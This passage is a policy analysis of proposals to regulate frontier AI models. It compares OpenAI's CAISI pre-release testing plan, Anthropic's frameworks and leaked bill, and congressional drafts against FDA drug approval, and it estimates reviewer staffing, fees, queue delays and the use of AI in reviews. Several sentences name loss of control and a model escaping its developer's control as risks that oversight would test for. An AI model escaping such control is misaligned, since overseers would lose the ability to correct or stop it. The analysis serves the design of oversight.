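| OpenAI, June | Public release of a top model | CAISI | Set by law, and the developer can release if CAISI is late | Nobody | Taxpayers |
| Anthropic, June | Size of the developer and its models | Developer, then an outside evaluator | Risk reports every six months | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Taxpayers or a shared industry fund |
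| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Periodic evaluation of the developer and its models | Registered outside evaluators | 72 hours to report an imminent danger | Federal government, in narrow cases | Developers may pay |
| FDA, for comparison | Every new drug | Sponsor, then FDA reviewers | Usually 8 or 12 months, and the drug waits if the FDA is late | FDA | Mostly companies, through fees |

Neither OpenAI's plan nor Anthropic's June plan is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. OpenAI's plan requires a government test before release, but the government couldn't refuse the release. Anthropic's plan includes a power to block models but doesn't make developers wait for an outside review before each release.

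### OpenAI's deadline and CAISI's capacity

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent. Once the center had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model's abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it was short of people or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

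Khan objects that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. Suppose developers submit 12 models and CAISI can finish eight evaluations before the deadlines. The other four could go on sale without an evaluation, whereas four drugs at the FDA would have to wait. A developer could also use up the time before the deadline by answering CAISI's questions slowly, unless the law stopped the clock while CAISI waited for answers, as the FDA's goals for devices do.

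The deadline would also weaken the industry's reason to pay for reviewers. Drug companies pay user fees to avoid delays, but under OpenAI's plan a staff shortage at CAISI would not delay developers. OpenAI has still urged policymakers to give CAISI more money, according to the Associated Press, though other developers might prefer a weak CAISI.

There is a good argument for some kind of deadline. Without one, officials could keep a model off the market indefinitely by never finishing the evaluation, and the Fable case makes that fear more reasonable. Khan accepts that not wanting a single government office to control releases is legitimate. She suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission, or Congress could match CAISI's funding to its workload.

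Neither change would let CAISI stop a dangerous model. Khan thinks public disclosure and legal liability may be enough for most risks, but not for a catastrophe, because a lawsuit can't undo it.

Khan estimates that a House draft bill from June implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. She expects computing power to be a smaller problem than staff, because testing a model takes much less of it than training one. The center would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts and build secure computer systems for classified work. Special hiring rules could help it recruit faster but wouldn't close the gap in pay.

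Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet either. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or how much AI is speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement). OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop these measurements later, with help from the companies.

OpenAI's plan would also override state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan warns that Congress could cancel these laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework.

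Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private companies to carry out further assessments. Governments usually hire private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster to set up and more independent. She notes, however, that the work could grow as developers make more versions of their models and use more models internally.

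Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly predicts in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will produce so many promising drugs that they will overload the FDA's current system. He suggests that regulators prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. If AI also speeds up AI development, only a handful of companies could overload a regulator of AI models.

### Anthropic's power to block

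Anthropic would regulate only large developers. A company would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A company that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $100 million and spends $300 million on research would be exempt, but it would be covered if its research spending rose to $1.2 billion. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might later add a threshold based on what models can do, since dangerous ones may become cheaper to train.

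Covered developers would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to report on these risks every six months and include any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. They would also have to publish a document about a new model if it was much more capable than their earlier ones in a risky area, or had much weaker safeguards than a similar model. They would not need a new document for a minor update, but they would need one if they removed the safeguards against cyberattacks.

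An outside evaluator would see the full risk report, test the developer's best models and publish a review. Anthropic proposes ways to stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. For example, a government agency could rate evaluators by the quality of their work and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. In one, an agency could act if the developer hadn't completed the required reports, or if a report or evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could also act if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

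An evaluator might find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon despite its safeguards. The agency could then bar the developer's next model and, if the danger was great enough, restrict the current one. But the current model might already have been in use for months.

Anthropic also lists possible limits on the agency. The agency might have to ask a court to impose penalties, or be forbidden to act on its own judgement of the risk. Under the second limit, it could do nothing if its experts thought a model was dangerous but the developer and the evaluator had both called it safe. FDA reviewers, by contrast, can redo a sponsor's analysis and refuse a drug because they disagree with it. The second limit would protect developers from a biased agency, but it would also make a careless evaluator much more dangerous.

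Amodei describes a stricter system in his essay. He compares frontier models to aircraft and says the government should block or reverse a release if the model does not meet high safety standards. He would limit this power to the same four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

### The leaked draft

The October draft bill set a higher threshold for government action. According to Bot Mutiny, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill left out automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

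The word "imminent" could cause the most difficulty, because evaluators may find that a model can give useful help with a biological weapon without knowing whether anyone plans to use it that way. The June framework requires only a "significant" risk, which would be easier to show.

Anthropic said the draft represented its June proposals. Many supporters of AI regulation were angry that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might leave the government with less power to prevent a release than it has now. The Fable case makes this plausible, since the government stopped that model without meeting any such test. Whether the draft would have removed that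 power depends on how it treated export controls and other existing laws.

### Other proposals

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require twice-yearly audits of frontier developers and suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The two representatives are also behind the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim considers much stronger than Anthropic's leaked draft.

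In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

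The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to make it legally binding.

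In November, Amodei (2026) went further than Anthropic's earlier plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply to use inside the company, which a rule about public release would not cover.

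The FDA-style approval that Hinton called for in October is simpler and more demanding. If it worked like drug approval, a model would have to stay off the market until the regulator approved it, however long that took.

### Who would pay

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes a user fee like the FDA's, which would make developers pay for the government's own reviewers. OpenAI asks Congress to fund CAISI, and the House draft from June also appears to rely on public money. The funding for the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft is less clear.

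Developers would still pay for some of the checking. OpenAI's plan would have each large developer hire an outside auditor once a year, and Anthropic's leaked draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. This rule would stop developers from paying only for favorable results, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

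Anthropic's June plan comes closer to the FDA's system. One of its options is a common industry fund, which would pay evaluators so that none of them depends on a single developer. The FDA pools its fees for much the same reason. But the fund would pay private evaluators, so CAISI would still need Congress to fund its staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* that it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations, including METR. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to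 delay publication.

Embedding evaluators in a company is closer to supervising the company than to approving a product. The evaluators can learn about unreleased models, and may notice if staff ignore a safety problem or if an awkward test result goes unreported. A reviewer who sees only a finished application could miss all of this.

But the evaluators have much less power than bank examiners because their access depends on the company's consent. METR's team at Anthropic is also about a third the size of the teams the Federal Reserve assigned to the largest bank groups. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which could guarantee them access at every large developer. Their reports would then be more useful to a regulator with the power to act on them.

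### The charge of regulatory capture

Many people suspect that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

One version of the charge is that large developers want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their plans cover only the most capable models or the largest companies. Given Anthropic's thresholds, this reply is fairly good for a small startup but weaker for a company about to cross them, which would face the cost of audits and evaluations just as it became a serious competitor. Khan points out that OpenAI hasn't said where its threshold would be or who would bear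 the costs, so nobody can tell yet how much protection small companies would get.

Critics of Anthropic's leaked draft made nearly the opposite complaint, that the company wanted rules too weak to restrain it. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its stated concern for safety. Both complaints could be true of a law that burdened newcomers with paperwork but seldom let the government stop an established company.

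Companies' support for a rule is weak evidence against it. Drug companies supported user fees, which strengthened the FDA. It is more useful to ask who would choose the tests, employ the testers and decide what counts as a failure.

Khan thinks companies could gain their most lasting influence through the choice of tests. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Even a strict law would achieve little if the tests were easy to pass. She recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them and keep the final say.

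CAISI would also need to hire people from the companies it tests, because few others have the right experience. Some might go easy on a former employer, or on a company they hoped to join later. Khan suggests keeping them away from cases involving former employers and making them wait before they return to industry. These rules would make the center more trustworthy, but could put off some of the experts it most needs.

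## How many reviewers, what fees and how much delay AI approval would need

No US agency approves AI models, so nobody knows how much work it would take. The FDA's figures allow a rough estimate, using

staff-years = firms × submissions per firm × staff-years per submission.

Suppose a deep review of one model takes 10 staff-years. The FDA's reviewers spend nearly four on a drug with a new active ingredient. Only about half of the drug program's staff time goes to direct review, so management, policy and other support bring the total to nearly eight. An AI model might take longer because reviewers would have fewer settled tests. Suppose each staff-year costs $341,000, which FDA figures give as the drug program's average, including rent and computer systems.

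The numbers of firms and submissions in this table are assumptions too. In the last row, 1 percent of the models get a deep review and the others get 0.1 staff-years each, or about 200 hours.

| Case | Firms | Submissions per firm | Total submissions | Staff-years | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few leading firms | 5 | 6 | 30 | 300 | $102 million |
| A wider industry | 20 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | $682 million |
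| A thousand firms, all deep review | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 60,000 | $20.5 billion |
| A thousand firms, tiered | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 1,194 | $407 million |

Deep review looks affordable for five firms. For a thousand, it would take nearly 12 times the staff of the FDA's whole drug program. Tiering cuts the cost by 98 percent, because

60 × 10 + 5,940 × 0.1 = 1,194,

but then the regulator looks closely at only 60 models and has to choose the right ones. Suppose 1 percent of the other 5,940 are dangerous and light review catches half of those. About 30 dangerous models would still go on sale. Giving deep review to another 1 percent of the submissions would add 594 staff-years, or about $203 million a year.

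AI experts also cost more than drug reviewers, and testing models takes computing power. If a staff-year cost $1 million and each deep review used $5 million of computing, the review would cost $15 million instead of $3.4 million. The five-firm case would then cost $450 million a year, the 20-firm case $3 billion and the tiered case about $1.5 billion.

The industry could easily pay the smallest of these bills. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page from a research group that tracks AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $450 million is about 1 percent of what the company would spend on them in a year. The $100 million a year in public money that Khan infers from the House draft bill would almost cover the five-firm case at the FDA's average cost, but fewer than seven deep reviews at the higher prices.

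Hiring would be harder than raising the money. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 report in which people with doctorates in AI ranked government below universities and companies for career growth, colleagues and the freedom to pursue their own research. Higher pay would not solve those problems. The FDA filled 151 new posts in the first year of its 2022 fee deal. An AI regulator that hired 150 people a year and lost none would take two years to reach 300 staff and more than 13 years to reach 2,000. The Federal Aviation Administration already has a technical staff between those sizes, with over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts in its aircraft certification service.

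### How many models companies release

Published counts of AI models can replace the assumed number of submissions, but they vary widely because they measure different things.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 notable models from 2025, using a list that Epoch AI selects by hand. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5 and Meta 3. These five US companies averaged about nine models each, rather than the assumed six, which raises the smallest estimate from 300 staff-years to 460.

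*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed various amounts of training computation. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI computing power, assumed what share of it developers would spend on training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By their middle estimate, the number of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations will rise from 45 at the end of 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028. That implies about 32 new models in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The workload would be steadier if the threshold were instead a tenth of the computation used to train the largest model so far, which only 14 to 16 new models a year would meet.

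Two individuals have counted releases by the major AI companies. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) found that the companies together released a flagship model every 38 days in 2023, every 14 days in 2025 and every 8 days so far in 2026. Tunguz (2026), an investor, counted about 20 releases of all kinds a month since November 2025.

| What the regulator reviews | Source | Models a year | Staff-years at 10 each | Cost at $341,000 each |
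|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models near the frontier | Kumar and Manning | 15 | 150 | $51 million |
| New models above 10²⁵ operations, 2026 | Kumar and Manning | 32 | 320 | $109 million |
| Flagship models at the 2026 pace | Segreto | 46 | 460 | $157 million |
| New models above 10²⁵ operations, 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 48 | 480 | $164 million |
| Notable models worldwide, 2025 | Stanford HAI | 95 | 950 | $324 million |
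| Every release by a major company | Tunguz | 240 | 2,400 | $818 million |

The largest estimate is 16 times the smallest, even though the same few companies account for much of each estimate. So the legal definition of a new submission matters at least as much as the number of firms the law covers.

Most of these figures are probably low. Kumar and Manning used a database that leaves out some models, and they did not count versions that other companies modify. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ operations by mid-2025, without counting variants separately, and could not rule out another 22.

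More frequent releases would also raise the total. A company that released four models every seven weeks would submit about 30 a year, as many as all five firms together in the first estimate.

Four deep reviews would take 40 staff-years. If the models were closely related, the regulator could review the first in full and check only what had changed in the others. For high-risk devices, the FDA spends about 8 percent as long on a significant change as on an original application. At the same ratio, reviewing the four models would take 12.5 staff-years. This saving is safe only if reviewers can tell a small change from a large one before they have tested the model.

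A rule covering everything people publish would fail the way the e-cigarette rule did. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most are ordinary software rather than new models, but spending even one hour on each project would take about 2,700 staff-years.

### How queues grow

A regulator also needs spare capacity, because submissions don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, a single team reviews one submission at a time, submissions arrive at random, and some reviews happen to take much longer than others. If *u* is the share of the team's capacity in use, the average wait before a review begins is

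*u* / (1 − *u*) × the average review time.

When a review team works at 80 percent of capacity, the wait is four times as long as the review, and at 95 percent it is 19 times as long. The wait grows so fast because the team can't save idle days for a busy month.

The next table assumes reviews take 30 days on average. The last column uses the standard formula for ten teams that share one queue and can each review any model.

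| Share of capacity in use | Average wait, one team | Average wait, ten teams |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | Less than a day |
| 80% | 120 days | 6 days |
| 90% | 270 days | 20 days |
| 95% | 570 days | 50 days |

Ten teams do much better because a submission waits only if all of them are busy. A regulator that handles many submissions with many teams can therefore keep its staff busier than a small one can, without making anyone wait longer. This slightly weakens the claim that close oversight is possible only when there are few firms.

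Real queues would probably be longer than those in the last column. The teams would be only partly interchangeable, because a specialist in biological weapons can't take over a cybersecurity review. Releases also tend to cluster. On Epoch AI's list of reasoning models that each set a new record, the first three gaps between releases were 96, 104 and 16 days.

The five-firm regulator would need 375 staff-years instead of 300, at a cost of $128 million, to keep 20 percent of its capacity free. That margin could disappear within a year. A regulator with enough staff to review the 26 flagship models a year that Segreto's 2025 pace implies, and the same 20 percent to spare, could handle about 33. At the 2026 pace of 46, it would fall behind by 13 models in the first year, and the backlog would keep growing until the regulator hired more reviewers or cut back its reviews.

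### What a delay costs

A standard drug review takes about 10 months after the FDA accepts the application. If the drug then sells for 12 years before cheap copies appear, the review time equals 7 percent of its commercial life. AI models go out of date much faster, so the same delay would equal a much larger share of theirs.

How much faster depends on what counts as the end of a model's commercial life. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model ability for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

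A model can still be valuable after it loses first place, so the arrival of a free rival may be a better measure of how long its value lasts. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A downloadable model of similar ability is roughly equivalent to a generic drug that arrives when a patent expires.

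| Assumed commercial life | 30-day delay | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8% | 25% |
| Four months | 25% | 75% |
| Seven weeks | 61% | 184% |

These percentages probably overstate what a developer would lose, because customers keep using older models. Tunguz reports that 84 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, goes to models other than the most advanced. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures a model's life as how long scientists' use of it stays above half its peak, and lifespans are getting shorter by that measure too.

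A delay also hurts each developer less if its competitors face the same one. If every model comes out 30 days late, users get each improvement a month later, but no developer loses its place to another, and each lead lasts as long as it would have without the delay. A developer can also start a review before it finishes its own tests, and then the review delays release only by the time it continues after those tests end.

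Review delays would help competitors that don't need approval. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. If Chinese developers could release without waiting, a 90-day review would cut the average American lead among models on the market by about 43 percent, and the smallest lead by 75 percent. A 30-day review would cut the average lead by 14 percent. American developers could still use their unreleased models for their own research, so their lead in unreleased models might not shrink as much.

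A developer that releases four models in seven weeks finishes one about every 12 days. If each review took 90 days, the developer would always have about seven models waiting for approval, and the regulator would be approving models that the developer had already surpassed. It would probably combine its improvements into fewer, larger releases, which would reduce the number of reviews but increase the jumps in ability between releases.

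### Who should pay, and on what basis

Suppose the regulator needs $102 million a year for 30 submissions from five firms. The largest makes 12 submissions and earns $50 billion a year from AI. A newcomer makes one submission and earns $100 million. Together the five earn $100 billion. (All of these numbers are for illustration.)

| Type of fee | Largest firm pays | Newcomer pays | Newcomer's fee as a share of its revenue |
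|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $3.4 million per submission | $40.9 million | $3.4 million | 3.4% |
| 0.1 percent of AI revenue | $51.2 million | $0.1 million | 0.1% |
| Equal annual fee for each firm | $20.5 million | $20.5 million | 20% |

With a flat fee for each submission, income rises with the work. The fee also gives companies a reason, which e-cigarette makers lacked, not to submit dozens of trivial variants. But a developer might avoid the fee by describing a major change as a minor one.

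A fee based on revenue is easiest on newcomers, but half of the regulator's money would come from one company. A firm such as Google would have to separate its AI revenue from its other revenue, and would have a reason to keep the AI share small. The regulator's income would depend on sales, which might fall in a year when submissions rose.

An equal annual fee gives the steadiest income and is the hardest on newcomers. The FDA softens this by charging for each drug on sale instead of each company. That works well for drugs because there are about 43 fee-paying products for every full application fee. AI models don't stay on sale as long. If the five firms had 60 approved models in use and the regulator copied the FDA's split, the fees would be

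- application: 0.20 × $102.3 million / 30 = $682,000
- each model in use, per year: 0.80 × $102.3 million / 60 = $1,364,000.

Developers might then withdraw older models early to save money, and customers who had built products on them would have to switch. A modest flat fee for each submission plus an annual fee based on revenue would avoid the worst of these problems, though the regulator would still depend on a few large payers.

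With few payers, the regulator also can't waive fees as freely as the FDA does. Waiving one of the 30 flat fees would raise the others by only 3 percent, but waiving ten would raise them by 50 percent.

Fees may also keep rising after the system begins. A device industry negotiator complained in Fierce Biotech's *FDA formally kicks off medical device user fee negotiations* that the FDA collected $21 million in device fees in 2003 and had authority to collect over $427 million in fiscal 2026. Fees therefore grew about 14 percent a year. The agency also took on more work and promised faster decisions over that time, so the cost of each review did not necessarily rise as much.

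### Would approval drive out small firms?

If approval pushed small developers out, the industry would have few firms because of the regulation. The regulator's success in overseeing them would then be little evidence of whether it could oversee many.

The fee itself is unlikely to do this at the frontier. Training a model at the threshold proposed in *Certified Safe* cost about $150 million in 2024, and a $3.4 million fee is about 2 percent of that. But if that cost falls to $1 million by 2028, as the paper projects, the fee would be more than three times the cost of training. A regulator that required deep review of these cheaper models would price out most small developers, so it would need a lighter tier of review, public money or large waivers. At the FDA's average cost per staff-year, a light review taking 0.1 staff-years would cost about $34,000, not much more than the fee for a 510(k)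 device.

Waiting may hurt a small firm more than paying the fee. If a start-up spends $5 million a month on salaries and computing and has nothing else to sell, a 90-day review costs it $15 million, over four times the flat fee. A large company can keep selling its previous model during the review. Small firms also have to produce the evidence, and most can't afford an evaluation department.

Experience with regulators helps established firms as well. *Certified Safe* cites research finding that product approval can favour "larger, older producers", because companies that submit many products tend to get quicker decisions and have less to prove. It still argues that the burden on newcomers is easy to address, since its system would cover only the largest projects and some of the fees could fund subsidies and extra help for new entrants.

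This answer works for start-ups that stay small. Amodei's plan would likewise exempt small newcomers. But Khan describes audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it reaches the frontier. A sharp cutoff can also give a company a reason to stay below it. A fee that rose gradually with revenue would remove the sudden jump in fees, but not in testing and delay.

### Private evaluators

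The regulator could accredit private organizations to do part of each review. They could pay higher salaries than the government and hire without waiting for Congress, but the total number of experts needed would not fall. Suppose a private evaluator does eight of the 10 staff-years of work on each review, and the regulator spends two on the decision and one more checking the evaluator. With 200 submissions, the government would need 600 staff-years instead of 2,000, but the total would rise to 2,200.

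It is unclear whether private firms could find those people. Khan writes that hardly any organizations are now qualified to audit frontier AI. She considers as a precedent FedRAMP, a US program in which accredited private firms check the security of cloud services for the government. In Europe, a shortage of qualified device certifiers led to a long backlog.

Private evaluators would help most if there were hundreds of submissions. Khan's case for government testing is stronger when there are only a handful of developers and a few dozen models.

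The regulator could save more labour by having developers run standard automated tests and send in the results. *Certified Safe* suggests this for the more trusted developers, with academic experts consulting on particular projects. Only the officials who made the main decisions would then need rare expertise. But reviewers would have to repeat some of the tests, because a developer could otherwise choose the settings that made its model look safest.

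### Using AI to review AI

AI could help reviewers read documents, write tests and search for weaknesses. There is good evidence that it can search for weaknesses on a large scale. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* that 21 major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The regulator could use similar models to attack a new model's safeguards far more often than human testers could.

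Judging the results is a different task, and much of a senior reviewer's value in it comes from learning from experience. The same newsletter describes a test in which models played a complicated board game repeatedly. As of July, Epoch AI saw little sign that the models learned from experience.

The FDA has had mixed results with Elsa, an AI tool it gave its staff in 2025. Employees told CNN that Elsa sometimes invented studies, Fierce Biotech reported. Most of the scientists who used it did so for tasks such as summarizing meetings, and it could not yet help directly with product reviews. Models have improved much since then, but a regulator would still have to check that the evidence cited in an AI-written review exists. It would also need to avoid relying on a model from the company under review, or on one with the same weaknesses the regulator is looking for.

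The saving depends on how much of the work people must still do themselves. Suppose AI makes 60 percent of a review five times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A 10-staff-year review then takes

10 × (0.4 + 0.6 / 5) = 5.2 staff-years.

With AI assisting reviewers, the regulator would need 1,040 staff-years for 200 submissions instead of 2,000, and would save about $327 million a year before paying for the AI. Even if AI did its share instantly, each review would still take four staff-years. But developers have the same tools, and if AI helped them double their submissions to 400, the regulator would need 2,080 staff-years, slightly more than it would need for 200 submissions without AI.
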